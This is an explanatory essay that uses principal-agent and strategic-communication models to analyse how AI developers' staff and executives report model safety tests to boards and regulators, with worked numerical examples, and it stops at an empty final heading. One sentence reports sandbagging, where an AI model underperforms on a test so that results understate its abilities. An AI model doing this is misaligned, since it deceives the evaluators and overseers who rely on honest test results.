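# Biased Safety Reporting: What Principal-Agent and Communication Models Predict About AI Developers' Reports to Boards and Regulators

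## Who reports to whom, and what counts as a biased report

In safety reporting, the people who test or run a system report on its hazards to the people who can restrict it. For example, a plant inspector reports to a manager, and a drug company reports to a regulator. The reporter often loses something when the news is bad, and the reader often has no other way to learn it. Economists study this situation with principal-agent theory and models of strategic communication. Principal-agent theory covers cases where one party relies on another whose interests differ from its own. Models of strategic communication show how much a reader can learn from someone with a stake in the reader's decision.

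The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are a recent case. They test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended network, and the results affect whether and how they release the models. The developers hold most of this information. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, describe an "inherent information deficit between industry and government". Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, found "systemic opacity in key areas" across the industry and recommended that the state trust developers but verify their claims.

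### The reporting chain

At a large developer, evaluators run the tests, team leads or an advisory group turn the results into an assessment, executives decide on release, and a board oversees the executives. Regulators and the public read what the company sends out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 give the details. The OpenAI arrangements may not last. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company is revising the framework. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of press coverage, reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team and moved the duties to other groups.

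Evaluators know the most but decide little. They have seen the transcripts, and they know which attacks they tried and which they had no time for. At Anthropic, internal experts carry out the assessment and draft the Risk Report, which covers the dangers of the company's models together and appears every three to six months. We can only infer what evaluators stand to lose, but their readers are also their employers, and a finding of danger can delay a launch that many colleagues have worked on. Such a finding can also raise the standing of the team that made it.

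Under OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group summarises evaluators' findings for executives. It reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and sends a recommendation to the company's leadership, meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair, may reappoint members when their one-year terms end, and can decide without the group. A member who recommends against a launch is thus writing to the person who controls their reappointment. This does not show that any member has softened a recommendation, but the economic models start from this kind of dependence.

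Executives know less than evaluators about the tests but more about money, rivals and plans. At both companies, they make the decision. Bad news also hurts them, because they may have to delay a model that crosses a capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards). Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

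Executives report to the board. At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, approve the Risk Report. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decision and the internal feedback. The Trust is a separate body whose arrangements insulate the trustees from financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's description quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves only when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision, meaning the company argues that its models add relatively little to the danger other developers' models already pose. At OpenAI, a board committee can require reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Both boards depend heavily on what the people they oversee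 choose to tell them, though Anthropic also lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously and gives its board quarterly updates on those reports.

Regulators are further removed from the company. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, OpenAI documents its risk assessment in a model report and decides for itself whether an incident meets the legal criteria for reporting. The regulator can then ask for more information, impose restrictions or take no action, and the company has an interest in which it chooses. The public gets the least information. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with redactions, discloses that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason for it. Outside readers decide whether to buy a company's products, invest in it, apply for a job there or press for new laws.

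In economics, a *principal* is anyone who relies on someone else's work or information, and an *agent* is anyone who supplies it and has interests of their own. The same person can be both. The CEO, for example, is the evaluators' principal and the board's agent. Below, *overseer* means anyone who receives a safety report and can act on it.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose an overseer must judge whether a new model is safe. Before any test, she thinks it is safe with probability 0.7. This is her *prior belief*, and it might come from the record of earlier models. A test gives the right answer 90% of the time, for safe and unsafe models alike, and the evaluator reports that the model passed. How sure should she now be that the model is safe?

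It helps to picture 100 models like this one.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Unsafe | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

Of the 66 models that pass, 63 are safe, so her belief should rise to 63/66, or about 95%. After a fail it should drop to 7/34, about 21%. This is *Bayesian updating*: she revises the prior according to how likely the evidence would be if the model were safe and if it were not. As a formula,

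P(safe | pass) = P(pass | safe) × P(safe) / P(pass) = 0.9 × 0.7 / 0.66 ≈ 0.95.

The two possible beliefs, weighted by how often each occurs, average to the prior: 0.66 × 0.955 + 0.34 × 0.206 ≈ 0.70. So an overseer who understands the test, and how the evaluator reports on it, can't expect to become more confident on average. If a reporting system leaves overseers more confident on average than the record warrants, they have misunderstood something about the prior, the test or the reporter.

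The evaluator can have two advantages over her. He has seen the result and she hasn't (*hidden information*), and she can't observe how hard he looked (*hidden effort*). Testing an AI model for a dangerous ability takes work, since a model may fail at a task under one prompt and manage it under another. Testers call drawing out its best performance elicitation. Suppose a half-hearted evaluator catches only half of the unsafe models, while safe ones pass as often as before. The report still reads "pass", but 15 unsafe models now pass alongside the 63 safe ones, so the chance that a passing model is safe is 63/78, or about 81%.

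### Inflated reports, lost information, misled overseers

People use "biased report" for three different things.

- An *inflated report* describes the system as safer than the reporter believes it to be.
- *Information loss* is whatever the reporter knows and the overseer can't recover from the report, even when she reads it sceptically.
- A *misled overseer* is one whose belief after reading is wrong in a predictable direction.

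Any of them can occur alone. For example, suppose evaluators at a company always write "99% safe" after a pass, when they believe 95%, and "60% safe" after a fail, when they believe 21%. Every report is inflated, but an overseer who knows this practice reads "60%" as a fail and arrives at 21%, so she loses no information and isn't misled.

Now suppose company policy is to send one sentence, "we have completed the test", whatever the result. The sentence is true and makes no claim about safety. The evaluator knows whether the model passed, but the overseer can't find out. She still puts the chance that the model is safe at 70%, and over many such models 70% are safe, so the report leaves her uninformed but doesn't mislead her.

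In the remaining case, the evaluator honestly reports the pass, the test's error rate and his own estimate of 95%. The overseer might take a pass for proof and raise her estimate to 100%, or she might ignore the report after years of inflated ones from other people and stay at 70%. Either way she is misled, with an estimate that is too high or too low, even though the report contains everything she needed.

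The distinction matters because the damage from a biased report depends on whether the overseer knows about the bias. Suppose she approves release whenever she is at least 90% sure a model is safe. With honest reports, she releases 66 of the 100 models, 3 of them unsafe. If the evaluator instead writes "pass" every time and she trusts him, she releases all 100, including 30 unsafe ones. If she knows he always writes "pass", she learns nothing from his reports and remains 70% sure of each model. She then withholds all 100, including the 63 safe models that actually passed the test. The testing is wasted even though the evaluator has deceived nobody.

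A long chain makes this worse. Suppose each person who handles the results turns half of the fails that reach them into passes. A reader who knows this should have about 80% confidence in a pass after one such person, 75% after two and 72% after three, which is hardly better than having no test. A reader who takes the report at face value has 95% confidence however long the chain is.

### Forms of bias, and what is not bias

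The crudest form is the *false statement*, such as reporting a fail as a pass. *Omission* can mislead without a false statement, as when an evaluator runs the test up to three times and reports only that the model passed. If the errors in repeated runs are independent, about 8 of the 30 unsafe models will pass instead of 3, and the chance that a passing model is safe will fall from 95% to 90%. In practice, a test that misses a danger once will probably miss it again, so the effect would be smaller. *Selective testing* happens earlier, when someone picks a test that is unlikely to find the problem. The evaluator who caught half of the unsafe models may have been lazy, or he may have chosen his method so that it would miss some of them, and the overseer sees the same report either way.

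*Favourable framing* presents all the facts, but in a flattering way. "The test catches nine unsafe models in ten" and "one unsafe model in ten gets through" describe the same test. A perfect Bayesian would draw the same conclusion from either sentence, so framing works only on readers who reason less than perfectly, as all real readers do. AI developers can frame risk favourably by reporting only how much their model adds to it. "We add little to the existing danger" and "the danger is high" can both be true of one model, and Anthropic's policy commits it to acknowledging significant absolute risk even where its own contribution to the total is small.

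*Delay* can also bias reporting, when bad news takes longer to reach the overseer than good news. A failing result that reaches the board a week after the launch is accurate but too late to inform the launch decision. A fixed schedule that treats good and bad results alike leaves the overseer somewhat worse off, but it isn't biased in either direction.

Honest error is different from all of these. Even a scrupulous evaluator passes 3 unsafe models in the example. Anthropic (2026) lists shortfalls from 2024 on its page of policy updates: one round of evaluations finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques such as taking the best of several attempts. The company judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. Such errors can lean one way without anyone intending it, since weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Readers can correct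 for this if they know which way the errors lean. OpenAI says in its governance framework that it treats a one-time test of capability as a lower bound.

Wishful thinking is harder to classify. Suppose a team lead sees a failed test result, persuades himself that the test malfunctioned, and sincerely reports a 70% chance that the model is safe when the evidence supports 21%. His report isn't inflated by the definition above, because it matches what he believes. It still misleads an overseer who relies on it, and a penalty for lying won't apply to him. The more an assessment depends on judgment, the more room there is for this kind of error. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". This doesn't establish that anyone's judgment was biased, but it does mean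 that such a bias would be hard to detect.

Sandbagging, in which an AI model itself underperforms on a test, is a separate problem because the evaluator may honestly report a result that understates what the model can do.

### Which way the bias runs

Developers have a reason to understate danger, but that doesn't mean they always do. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that under earlier versions of Anthropic's policy, crossing a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed it. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in February 2026, partly for this reason. They argue that if Anthropic had kept the commitment and relied on the escape clause for cases where competitors lagged behind, it would have had an incentive to call the marginal increase in risk small "even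 when it wasn't". They don't claim to have found Anthropic acting on these incentives.

But a developer may also have reason to exaggerate its model's dangerous abilities, because they can attract customers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's new model met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity: with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. A regulator reads that as a warning, but a security firm looking for a supplier may read it as a product description. So may an investor, and OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, according to the OECD summary. The designation also brings stricter safeguards, and Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A company that exaggerated its model's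 abilities would have to weigh the extra customers against burdens like these.

The direction of bias therefore depends on which reader the reporter has most in mind and what that reader will do next. A developer can bias a single document in both directions by overstating both what the model can do and how well the safeguards contain it. Incentives also differ within the company. A product manager with a launch date gains from a reassuring assessment, and the head of a safety team who wants more staff may gain from an alarming one.

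## Telling superiors what they want to hear

An evaluator whose bonus or promotion depends on his manager's judgment has a reason to agree with her, even when she would rather hear the truth. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that a firm can create this problem even if nobody there enjoys flattery, as long as it has to reward effort and can judge the work only by a supervisor's opinion.

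### Why firms pay for agreement

The economist Robin Hanson explains the model in a blog post, *Why Yes Men*. A boss needs to estimate some number, such as the best setting for a design. A worker can investigate, and the harder he works, the more accurate his finding. The boss would like to pay him for accuracy, but nobody will ever learn the true number, and she has only a rougher estimate of her own.

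That estimate is still somewhat useful for judging his work. Her estimate and his finding both depend on the truth, so a careful finding will usually be closer to her estimate than a careless one. She therefore pays him more the closer his report is to her estimate. This causes problems when he can find out what her estimate is.

Let *r* be his report, *b* the boss's estimate and *k* the strength of the incentive, and suppose he earns a fixed wage minus *k*(*r* − *b*)². He doesn't know *b* exactly. Given what he does know, he expects to lose

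*k* × [Var(*b*) + (*r* − E[*b*])²],

where E[*b*] is his best forecast of her opinion and Var(*b*) is his remaining uncertainty about it. Once he has finished investigating, he can't change the variance. He can make the other term zero by reporting *r* = E[*b*]. So his best report is his forecast of the boss's opinion, and his own belief about the truth matters only because it helps him predict hers.

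### An example where the verdict changes

Suppose the number is a system's safety margin. Zero is the company's standard, and a negative margin means the system falls short. The margin's prior distribution is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The evaluator's test gives a signal *s*, and the boss has her own estimate *b*. Each equals the true margin plus an error. The boss's remarks in meetings give the evaluator a hint *z*, which equals *b* plus another error. All three errors are independent and have variance 1.

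The test comes out badly, at *s* = −2, but the boss sounds cheerful, at *z* = +1. To find his honest estimate, the evaluator weights each piece of evidence by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The prior and the test each get a weight of 1. The hint gets only ½, because as evidence about the margin it contains both the boss's error and his own mishearing. His estimate is

(1 × 0 + 1 × (−2) + ½ × 1) / 2.5 = −0.6.

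He forecasts the boss's opinion from the hint, which is 1.6 above his estimate of the truth. The gap probably comes partly from her error and partly from his mishearing. Because both have the same variance, he attributes half the gap, 0.8, to her error and forecasts her opinion as −0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2. He therefore reports that the system meets the standard, although he believes it falls short.

Part of his shift towards the boss's view is reasonable. Without her hint he would have estimated −1, but her view is evidence, so he should move to −0.6. *Yes-Men and No-Men*, by Kim and Ryu, describes this kind of yes-man, who conforms because he can't ignore the information in an instruction even when his own evidence contradicts it. The pay scheme causes only the further shift from −0.6 to +0.2.

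This report is inflated because the boss is optimistic. If she were pessimistic, with *s* = +2 and *z* = −1, the same scheme would turn an honest report of +0.6 into −0.2. Conformity pulls reports towards the boss's opinion, so it makes a system look safer than it is only when she is already inclined to think it safe.

Knowing about the practice doesn't solve her problem. The evaluator reports 0.2*s* + 0.6*z*. She knows her own opinion and can subtract its influence, but she doesn't know how badly he misheard it. The corrected report is therefore only as informative as a test with an error variance of 10 instead of 1. Suppose her own estimate is +1. If she saw the raw test result of −2, she would settle on (−2 + 1)/3, or about −0.33, and reject the system. If she sees only his report of +0.2 and corrects it as well as she can, she settles on about +0.38 and approves the system. Her estimates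 are still right on average over many such cases, but she loses most of the information in the test.

### Honesty or effort

If the boss pays a flat wage, the evaluator gains nothing by agreeing with her, so even a mild dislike of lying is enough to make him report −0.6. With incentive pay, he weighs his dislike of lying against the money. Suppose he loses *m* times the squared distance between his report and his honest estimate, on top of the pay he loses by disagreeing with her. If *m* equals *k*, he reports −0.2, halfway between honesty and conformity. His report becomes positive only when *k* is more than three times *m*. Weaker incentives therefore bring the report closer to what he believes.

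But the boss introduced incentive pay to get him to work. On a flat wage he may run a quick test, or none at all, and honestly report that he found little. Prendergast shows that a firm may still do best without incentive contracts, because they would reduce honesty too much. This fits the numbers above, where a careful test reported with full conformity is as useful to the boss as an honestly reported raw result with ten times the error variance. She can therefore accept much less careful testing if the reports are honest.

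Conformity also makes the incentive less effective. If the evaluator has no hint about the boss's view, running the test reduces the expected squared gap between his report and her view from 2 to 1.5. If he has a hint, he can already guess her view fairly well, and the test reduces the gap only from 0.67 to 0.60. The boss would then need an incentive 7.5 times as strong to give him the same reason to run the test.

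Prendergast also concludes that conformity is likely to make decisions more centralised, which fits the example, since a boss who mostly hears her own opinion repeated loses little by deciding alone. Watching bosses more closely may not help, because they have superiors too. In *Favoritism in Organizations*, Prendergast and Topel argue that monitoring supervisors' decisions directly can create yes-men. They expect firms to make pay less sensitive to performance and to use bureaucratic procedures to allocate rewards.

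### If the boss keeps quiet, or the truth comes out

In the model, the worker misreports only if he knows something about the boss's opinion. Without the hint, his best forecast of her opinion is −1, which is also his honest estimate of the margin. Paying him for agreement then leads him to both make an effort and report honestly, so a boss who understood the model would not reveal her opinion until she had his report.

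Hanson objects that real bosses who have yes-men make their opinions plain instead of hiding them. He suggests that they may want to show dominance, or that they answer to bosses of their own. A manager whose staff disagree with him may look foolish to his superiors, so he makes sure the staff know what to say. Hanson offers this as a conjecture, but it seems plausible at a company with several layers of management.

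A worker who wants to look capable may instead disagree with his superior. In Kim and Ryu's model, if only the worker knows how accurate his information is, he may defy an instruction so that others will think he is capable. An evaluator with a reputation for independence might disagree more often than his evidence warrants.

The model also assumes that nobody ever learns the truth. Suppose instead that with probability *p* the true margin comes to light before the firm settles the evaluator's pay, and the firm then judges him against the truth. His best report becomes a weighted average of his two forecasts:

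*p* × (−0.6) + (1 − *p*) × 0.2 = 0.2 − 0.8*p*.

The report is zero at *p* = 0.25 and has the right sign above that. So even a moderate chance of being found out can be enough to correct the sign, though the report remains somewhat too high until *p* reaches 1.

Block (2001) relies on this kind of correction in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*. He argues that firms that depend on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the real problem lies in government, where no market corrects the mistake. His argument is strongest for products that fail quickly and often. A rare accident may happen years after the evaluator has collected his bonus, and a year without one is weak evidence that the system was safe. If the company drops a project because the evaluator warned against it, it may never learn whether he was right.

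### When a warning stops the project

*Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) models that last difficulty. The principal sets a pay scheme, and the agent decides how hard to work on a project. He then privately learns its chance of success and reports it to the principal, who continues or cancels the project. If she continues it, everyone eventually sees whether it succeeded, and the agent's pay can depend on the outcome. She can't pay him less than some minimum, and neither minds risk.

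An agent can report bad news without hurting himself if the principal's response doesn't affect the project's outcome. For example, she might license a rival technology as a backup while the original project carries on. The agent's pay still depends only on how the project turns out, so he loses nothing by telling her that it will probably fail, which shows that bad news is not inherently hard to communicate in this model.

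If a warning would lead the principal to cancel a project, an agent who gives one loses his chance of a success bonus, so she must pay him for the warning. In the best contract, he earns most if the project continues and succeeds, less if he warns her and she cancels, and least if it continues and fails. But the payment for warnings also attracts agents who haven't worked. Their projects have poor prospects more often, and once she cancels a project, she can't tell whether bad luck or laziness caused its poor prospects.

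A numerical example illustrates their formulas. Suppose a project earns 30 if it succeeds and loses 30 if it fails, so it's worth continuing on its own merits when the chance of success is at least one half. If the agent slacks, that chance is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If he works hard, higher chances become proportionally more likely, and the average rises from one half to two thirds. Hard work costs him 0.6, and the minimum pay is 0. The table compares four policies.

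| Policy | Profit before pay | Expected pay | Profit after pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard work, never cancel | 10.0 | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| Hard work, cancel below ½ | 12.5 | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| Hard work, cancel below ⅓ | 11.9 | 3.3 | 8.6 |
| Flat pay, no hard work, cancel below ½ | 7.5 | 0.0 | 7.5 |

If she never cancels, a success bonus of 3.6 is enough to make him work hard. If she cancels every project with a chance of success below one half, she must pay 3.6 for a warning, because an agent with a chance of exactly one half would otherwise keep quiet. A slacker would collect that payment half the time and a hard worker only a quarter of the time, so she has to double the success bonus to 7.2 to make hard work worthwhile again. The early warnings save her 2.5 on bad projects but cost her 2.7 in extra pay.

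The principal does better with a cutoff of one third. The agent then earns 1.62 for a warning and 4.86 for a success. She continues some projects that she expects to lose money on, because cancelling them would weaken the agent's incentive to work, which would cost her more than she saved. Levitt and Snyder prove that, in general, a principal who wants high effort should always continue some projects with a negative expected value.

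But she has to keep her promise. If the agent reports a chance of 40%, she expects to lose 6 on the project, even before paying him, and would like to cancel it. If he foresees that, the cutoff goes back to one half and her profit falls to 7.4. She would then do better with a contract that leads him to tell her nothing, which earns her 7.6. Levitt and Snyder suggest that a principal can commit to her promise by giving a team its own site and budget, or by being too busy to interfere. Letting the agent make the decision also works, since with these payments he would cancel exactly the projects below one third.

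The case for acting less on warnings is weaker for safety than in the model, where the principal bears the whole loss when a project fails. If a dangerous product harms people outside the company, a cutoff that maximises the company's profit lets too many bad projects through. The same concern applies to Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment. A milder response may make warnings easier to obtain, but outsiders also care about what happens after the warning.

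The case for rewarding people who give warnings is stronger, because it doesn't require anyone to ignore a warning. Honour codes and plea bargains already do something similar by punishing people less if they come forward than if they are caught. Levitt and Snyder also recommend independent auditors, who have nothing to hide because they didn't help create the problem. They add that auditors can lose this independence over time, because an auditor who later finds that he missed a fraud has a reason to hide his own mistake. An evaluator who passed last year's model has the same reason to hide a fault if this year's tests reveal that both models share it.

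Levitt and Snyder support their predictions with anecdotes and say that they lack the data for a direct test. Field studies of silence at work can address how often employees expect to suffer for giving a warning. Sun (2024) analyses a similar conflict, in which an agent can spend resources to hide bad news from an evaluator who decides whether and when to fire her. She hides it if she gains enough by doing so.

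### What chief executives tell their boards

Control matters more relative to money at the top of a company. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) describes a chief executive who wants his board's advice but doesn't want it to take decisions away from him. The more he tells the board, the better it can advise him, but the more able it is to overrule him.

In the 2005 working-paper version of Adams and Ferreira's model, shareholders first choose how independent the board is. The chief executive then learns something about the company's options and decides whether to share it with the board. Next, the board chooses how hard to monitor him, and more independent directors monitor harder because they lose less by opposing him. If monitoring succeeds, the board picks the project. Otherwise, it advises him and he decides.

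Suppose good advice from the board is worth 3 to a chief executive, and he loses 20 if the board overrules him. A friendly board would overrule him 5% of the time if he told it nothing and 15% of the time if he told it everything. Candour adds an expected loss of 2 (10% of 20), which is less than the advice is worth, so he shares what he knows. A board that monitors twice as hard would overrule him 10% of the time without the information and 30% with it. Candour now adds an expected loss of 4, so he keeps quiet. The tougher board therefore overrules him less often than the friendly one, 10% of the time rather than 15%, and does so with less information.

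In the full model the change is just as abrupt. The chief executive always shares his information up to some threshold of board independence, and never shares it beyond that. The threshold falls as he cares more about control. Shareholders may therefore prefer a board that is a little too friendly, because he would withhold his information from a stricter one.

Shareholders should choose a fully independent board over a friendly one if the chief executive cares little about control, because he will talk to either. They may also do so if the board often gets the information from someone else. In the example, a tough board with its own source would overrule him 30% of the time whether he talked or not. Adams and Ferreira conclude that making a board more independent won't improve oversight unless the board also gets better access to information.

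The other remedy is to separate the board's two jobs, advising and supervising. In some European countries, companies have a management board and a supervisory board. If the management board gives advice and passes nothing on, the chief executive can speak to it freely, and the supervisory board can be as strict as it likes. The supervisors learn less, so shareholders prefer this arrangement only when the chief executive values control highly. The drawback for safety is that he wouldn't be talking to the people with the power to stop him.

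Adams and Ferreira's model depends heavily on the assumptions that the chief executive wants the board's advice and that the board can't punish him for silence. If he thinks the directors have nothing to teach him, he will tell even a friendly board little. Adams and Ferreira justify the second assumption by arguing that outside directors often don't know what information they need. That is reasonable for a new business strategy but less so for a safety test the board ordered, because the directors know a result exists and can ask for it. The model therefore applies better to informal worries an executive could mention than to documents a policy requires him to send.

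### Managers who fear their staff

A board or chief executive could also go around the managers and ask junior staff directly. Friebel and Raith (2001) warn in *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication* that this may change whom the managers hire. In their model, a middle manager recruits a worker who may turn out to be better than he is. If she can prove this to the top manager, she gets the middle manager's job.

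Suppose a weak manager's project has a 40% chance of success with an able worker and a 20% chance with a weak one, and he keeps his job only if it succeeds. If workers can't speak to his superiors, he prefers the able worker because she gives him the better chance of staying. If an able worker can always get her message through, he is certain to lose his job to her, so he prefers the weak one. He is indifferent between them if the able worker has a 50% chance of getting her message through. More open communication can therefore leave the organisation with fewer people who have something useful to report.

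For this reason, Friebel and Raith argue that a strict chain of command is sometimes worthwhile even though it blocks information. In their model, it is always better than complete openness if the top manager has no control over hiring, openness has no other benefits, and the future matters no more than the present. Closer supervision of hiring or a smaller pay gap between ranks makes more openness worthwhile, and severance pay for displaced managers can do the same.

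The argument is about hiring and promotion, so it has little bearing on how anyone words a safety report. The evidence comes mostly from management writers who describe managers resenting staff who bypass them, which fits the theory but doesn't show that those managers went on to hire weaker people. An anonymous channel for reporting hazards should be less threatening to managers than the channel in the model, because a worker can't use an anonymous message to claim her manager's job, though he may still lose it if the hazard was his fault.

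### Reporters who care about the outcome

So far the reporter has cared about pay, control or his career, but many people who choose to work on safety also care whether the system is safe. In the yes-man example, an evaluator who dreads an accident and expects the boss to act on his report has a further reason to report −0.6. Levitt and Snyder give the example of an airline pilot, who reports faults in the aircraft because he flies in it. They suggest that an airline that distrusted its mechanics could send them on the flight too.

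Even an adviser who shares most of his superior's goals may mislead her, however. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who knows the merits of several projects and wants nearly the same things as his superior, except that he places no value on her option to reject them all. Suppose an evaluator is comparing two sets of safeguards for a model, and the board can also shelve the model. He and the board would agree about which safeguards are better, but he wants some version of the model to go ahead. If the board is likely to shelve the model when he recommends the less familiar set, he may recommend the familiar one even when the other is better.

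This happens when the alternative is moderately attractive, and it can leave both sides worse off than an honest recommendation would have. The evaluator in this example misreported which safeguards are better because he expected the board to reject the right answer. He wasn't trying to please his boss or protect his job.

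## Claims that cannot be checked

An evaluator loses nothing by writing that he considers a system safe, and the overseer may have no way to check the claim. Economists call such messages *cheap talk*. A test score usually comes with records that someone could inspect, but a safety report also contains claims like "we tried hard to make the model fail" and "we judge the remaining risk to be low". Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much such claims can convey when the *sender*, who has the information, and the *receiver*, who makes the decision, want somewhat different things. Here the sender is the evaluator and the receiver is the overseer.

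### Why "safe" is the vaguest message

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a course at MIT, works through the simplest version of the model. A system's true safety, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The evaluator knows θ and the overseer doesn't. She chooses an action *a*, such as how freely to let people use the system, and she wants it to equal θ. He wants it to be higher by an amount *b*, his bias. Their payoffs are

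overseer: −(*a* − θ)²  evaluator: −(*a* − θ − *b*)².

Complete honesty can't last when the developer is biased and its claims cannot be checked. If the board or regulator believed every number, the developer would report θ + *b*, the true value plus its bias. Once the recipient learned to subtract *b*, the developer would add more, and the reports would rise until they bunched at the top of the scale.

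Less precise messages can still be credible. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium (a pair of strategies, each the best response to the other), the scale divides into intervals, and the evaluator reveals only which interval the system is in. The overseer then chooses the midpoint of that interval, because every value inside it is equally likely.

The lengths of the intervals depend on the systems at the boundaries. Let *t*₀, *t*₁ and *t*₂ be three neighbouring boundaries, and consider a system at exactly *t*₁. The evaluator must be indifferent between naming the interval below it and the interval above it. If he preferred the upper one, he would also name it for systems slightly below *t*₁, and the boundary would be in the wrong place. His ideal action, *t*₁ + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

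*t*₁ + *b* = ½ × [(*t*₀ + *t*₁)/2 + (*t*₁ + *t*₂)/2].

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

*t*₂ − *t*₁ = (*t*₁ − *t*₀) + 4*b*.

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*, so if the lowest has length *x*, *N* intervals have a total length of *Nx* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. This total must equal 1 and *x* must be positive, so *N* intervals fit only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

When *b* = 0.05, that expression is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so at most three fit. Dividing the remaining 0.4 equally among them makes the lowest interval 0.133 long and puts the cuts at 0.133 and 0.467.

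| Message | True safety | Her action | Variance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.001 |
| "Doubtful" | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 | 0.009 |
| "Safe" | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 | 0.024 |

"Safe" is the vaguest of the three messages and covers more than half the scale. The overseer can take "unsafe" almost literally, because an evaluator who wants her to think well of the system would hardly say it about a good one. But he would like to call mediocre systems "safe" too. The message must cover enough of them to make her response lukewarm, or he would use it for even worse systems. As a result, an evaluator with an excellent system, at 0.95, has no message that would distinguish it from one at 0.5.

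The overseer's judgments are right on average. The systems the developer calls "safe" have an average safety of 0.733, and she sets her action at that level. She treats some of them too generously and others too strictly, and the errors cancel. But she knows too little to judge each system accurately. With no report, the variance of her error would be 1/12, or about 0.083. With these three messages it is about 0.016, which is much lower but still far from zero.

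The evaluator doesn't gain from his bias either. If he could commit to telling the truth, the overseer would lose nothing and he would lose only *b*², or 0.0025. Because he can't, she loses 0.016 and he loses 0.018, so both are worse off by the same amount. Promising to be honest wouldn't help, because the promise is also cheap talk.

A larger bias leaves room for fewer messages:

| Bias *b* | Most messages possible | "Safe" covers | Variance left |
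|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.74 to 1 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.47 to 1 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 to 1 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 to 1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.083 |

These figures are the best case. There is always another equilibrium in which the evaluator reports at random and the overseer ignores the reports, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Crawford and Sobel argued that people would settle on the equilibrium with the most intervals, since both prefer it. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and the result still holds.

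The model also doesn't explain inflated reports. Dean (2017) remarks in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk* that the sender could use the names of football teams as messages. All that matters is which systems he uses each message for. If everyone understands "safe" to mean "above 0.467", an evaluator who says it of a system at 0.5 hasn't exaggerated. So of the three things people call a biased report, pure cheap talk with a rational reader produces only information loss.

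The overseer could reduce the loss by letting the evaluator decide. At *b* = 0.05 the overseer would then lose only 0.0025, because the evaluator would set the action slightly too high but use everything he knows. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, cites Dessein's result that in this example delegation is better for the overseer whenever the bias is small enough for cheap talk to convey anything. This result is uncomfortable for anyone designing safety oversight, but it depends on the conflict being small and on the overseer's interests including those of everyone the system might harm.

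### When the only choice is to approve or reject

Many safety decisions have only two options, such as a board's choice to release a model or hold it back. An evaluator whose bonus depends on the launch may want a release whatever the tests found. Wolitzky notes that cheap talk can't be informative if the sender always wants the same one of two actions.

If one message gave a better chance of approval than another, every evaluator would send it, whether his system was safe or not, and the overseer would learn nothing from it. So all the messages that evaluators actually use must lead to the same chance of approval, which means that none of them can affect her decision.

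The evaluator in the earlier example wrote "pass" every time by assumption. Here he does so because he wants approval in every case and can offer only claims that cannot be checked.

This changes if the evaluator and the overseer share some interests. Suppose the overseer wants to approve systems whose expected safety is above 0.6, while the evaluator wants approval for any system above 0.3, perhaps because he would share the blame for a serious accident. The systems he recommends have an average safety of 0.65, so she follows his recommendation and avoids the worst 30%. If he wanted approval for everything above 0.1, the systems he recommended would average only 0.55, and she would do better to ignore him and reject them all. An evaluator can be useful without sharing the overseer's standards, but only if he would reject some systems himself.

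In theory, a second evaluator can help too. The overseer could ask two people who know the same facts and reject the system whenever they disagree. If each expects the other to report an unsafe system honestly, neither gains by calling it safe, because the overseer would reject it anyway. Wolitzky presents a general version of this argument and warns that its assumptions aren't necessarily realistic. The arrangement can also fail if both evaluators want approval, since they can get it by both saying "safe".

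### Options that look better than they are

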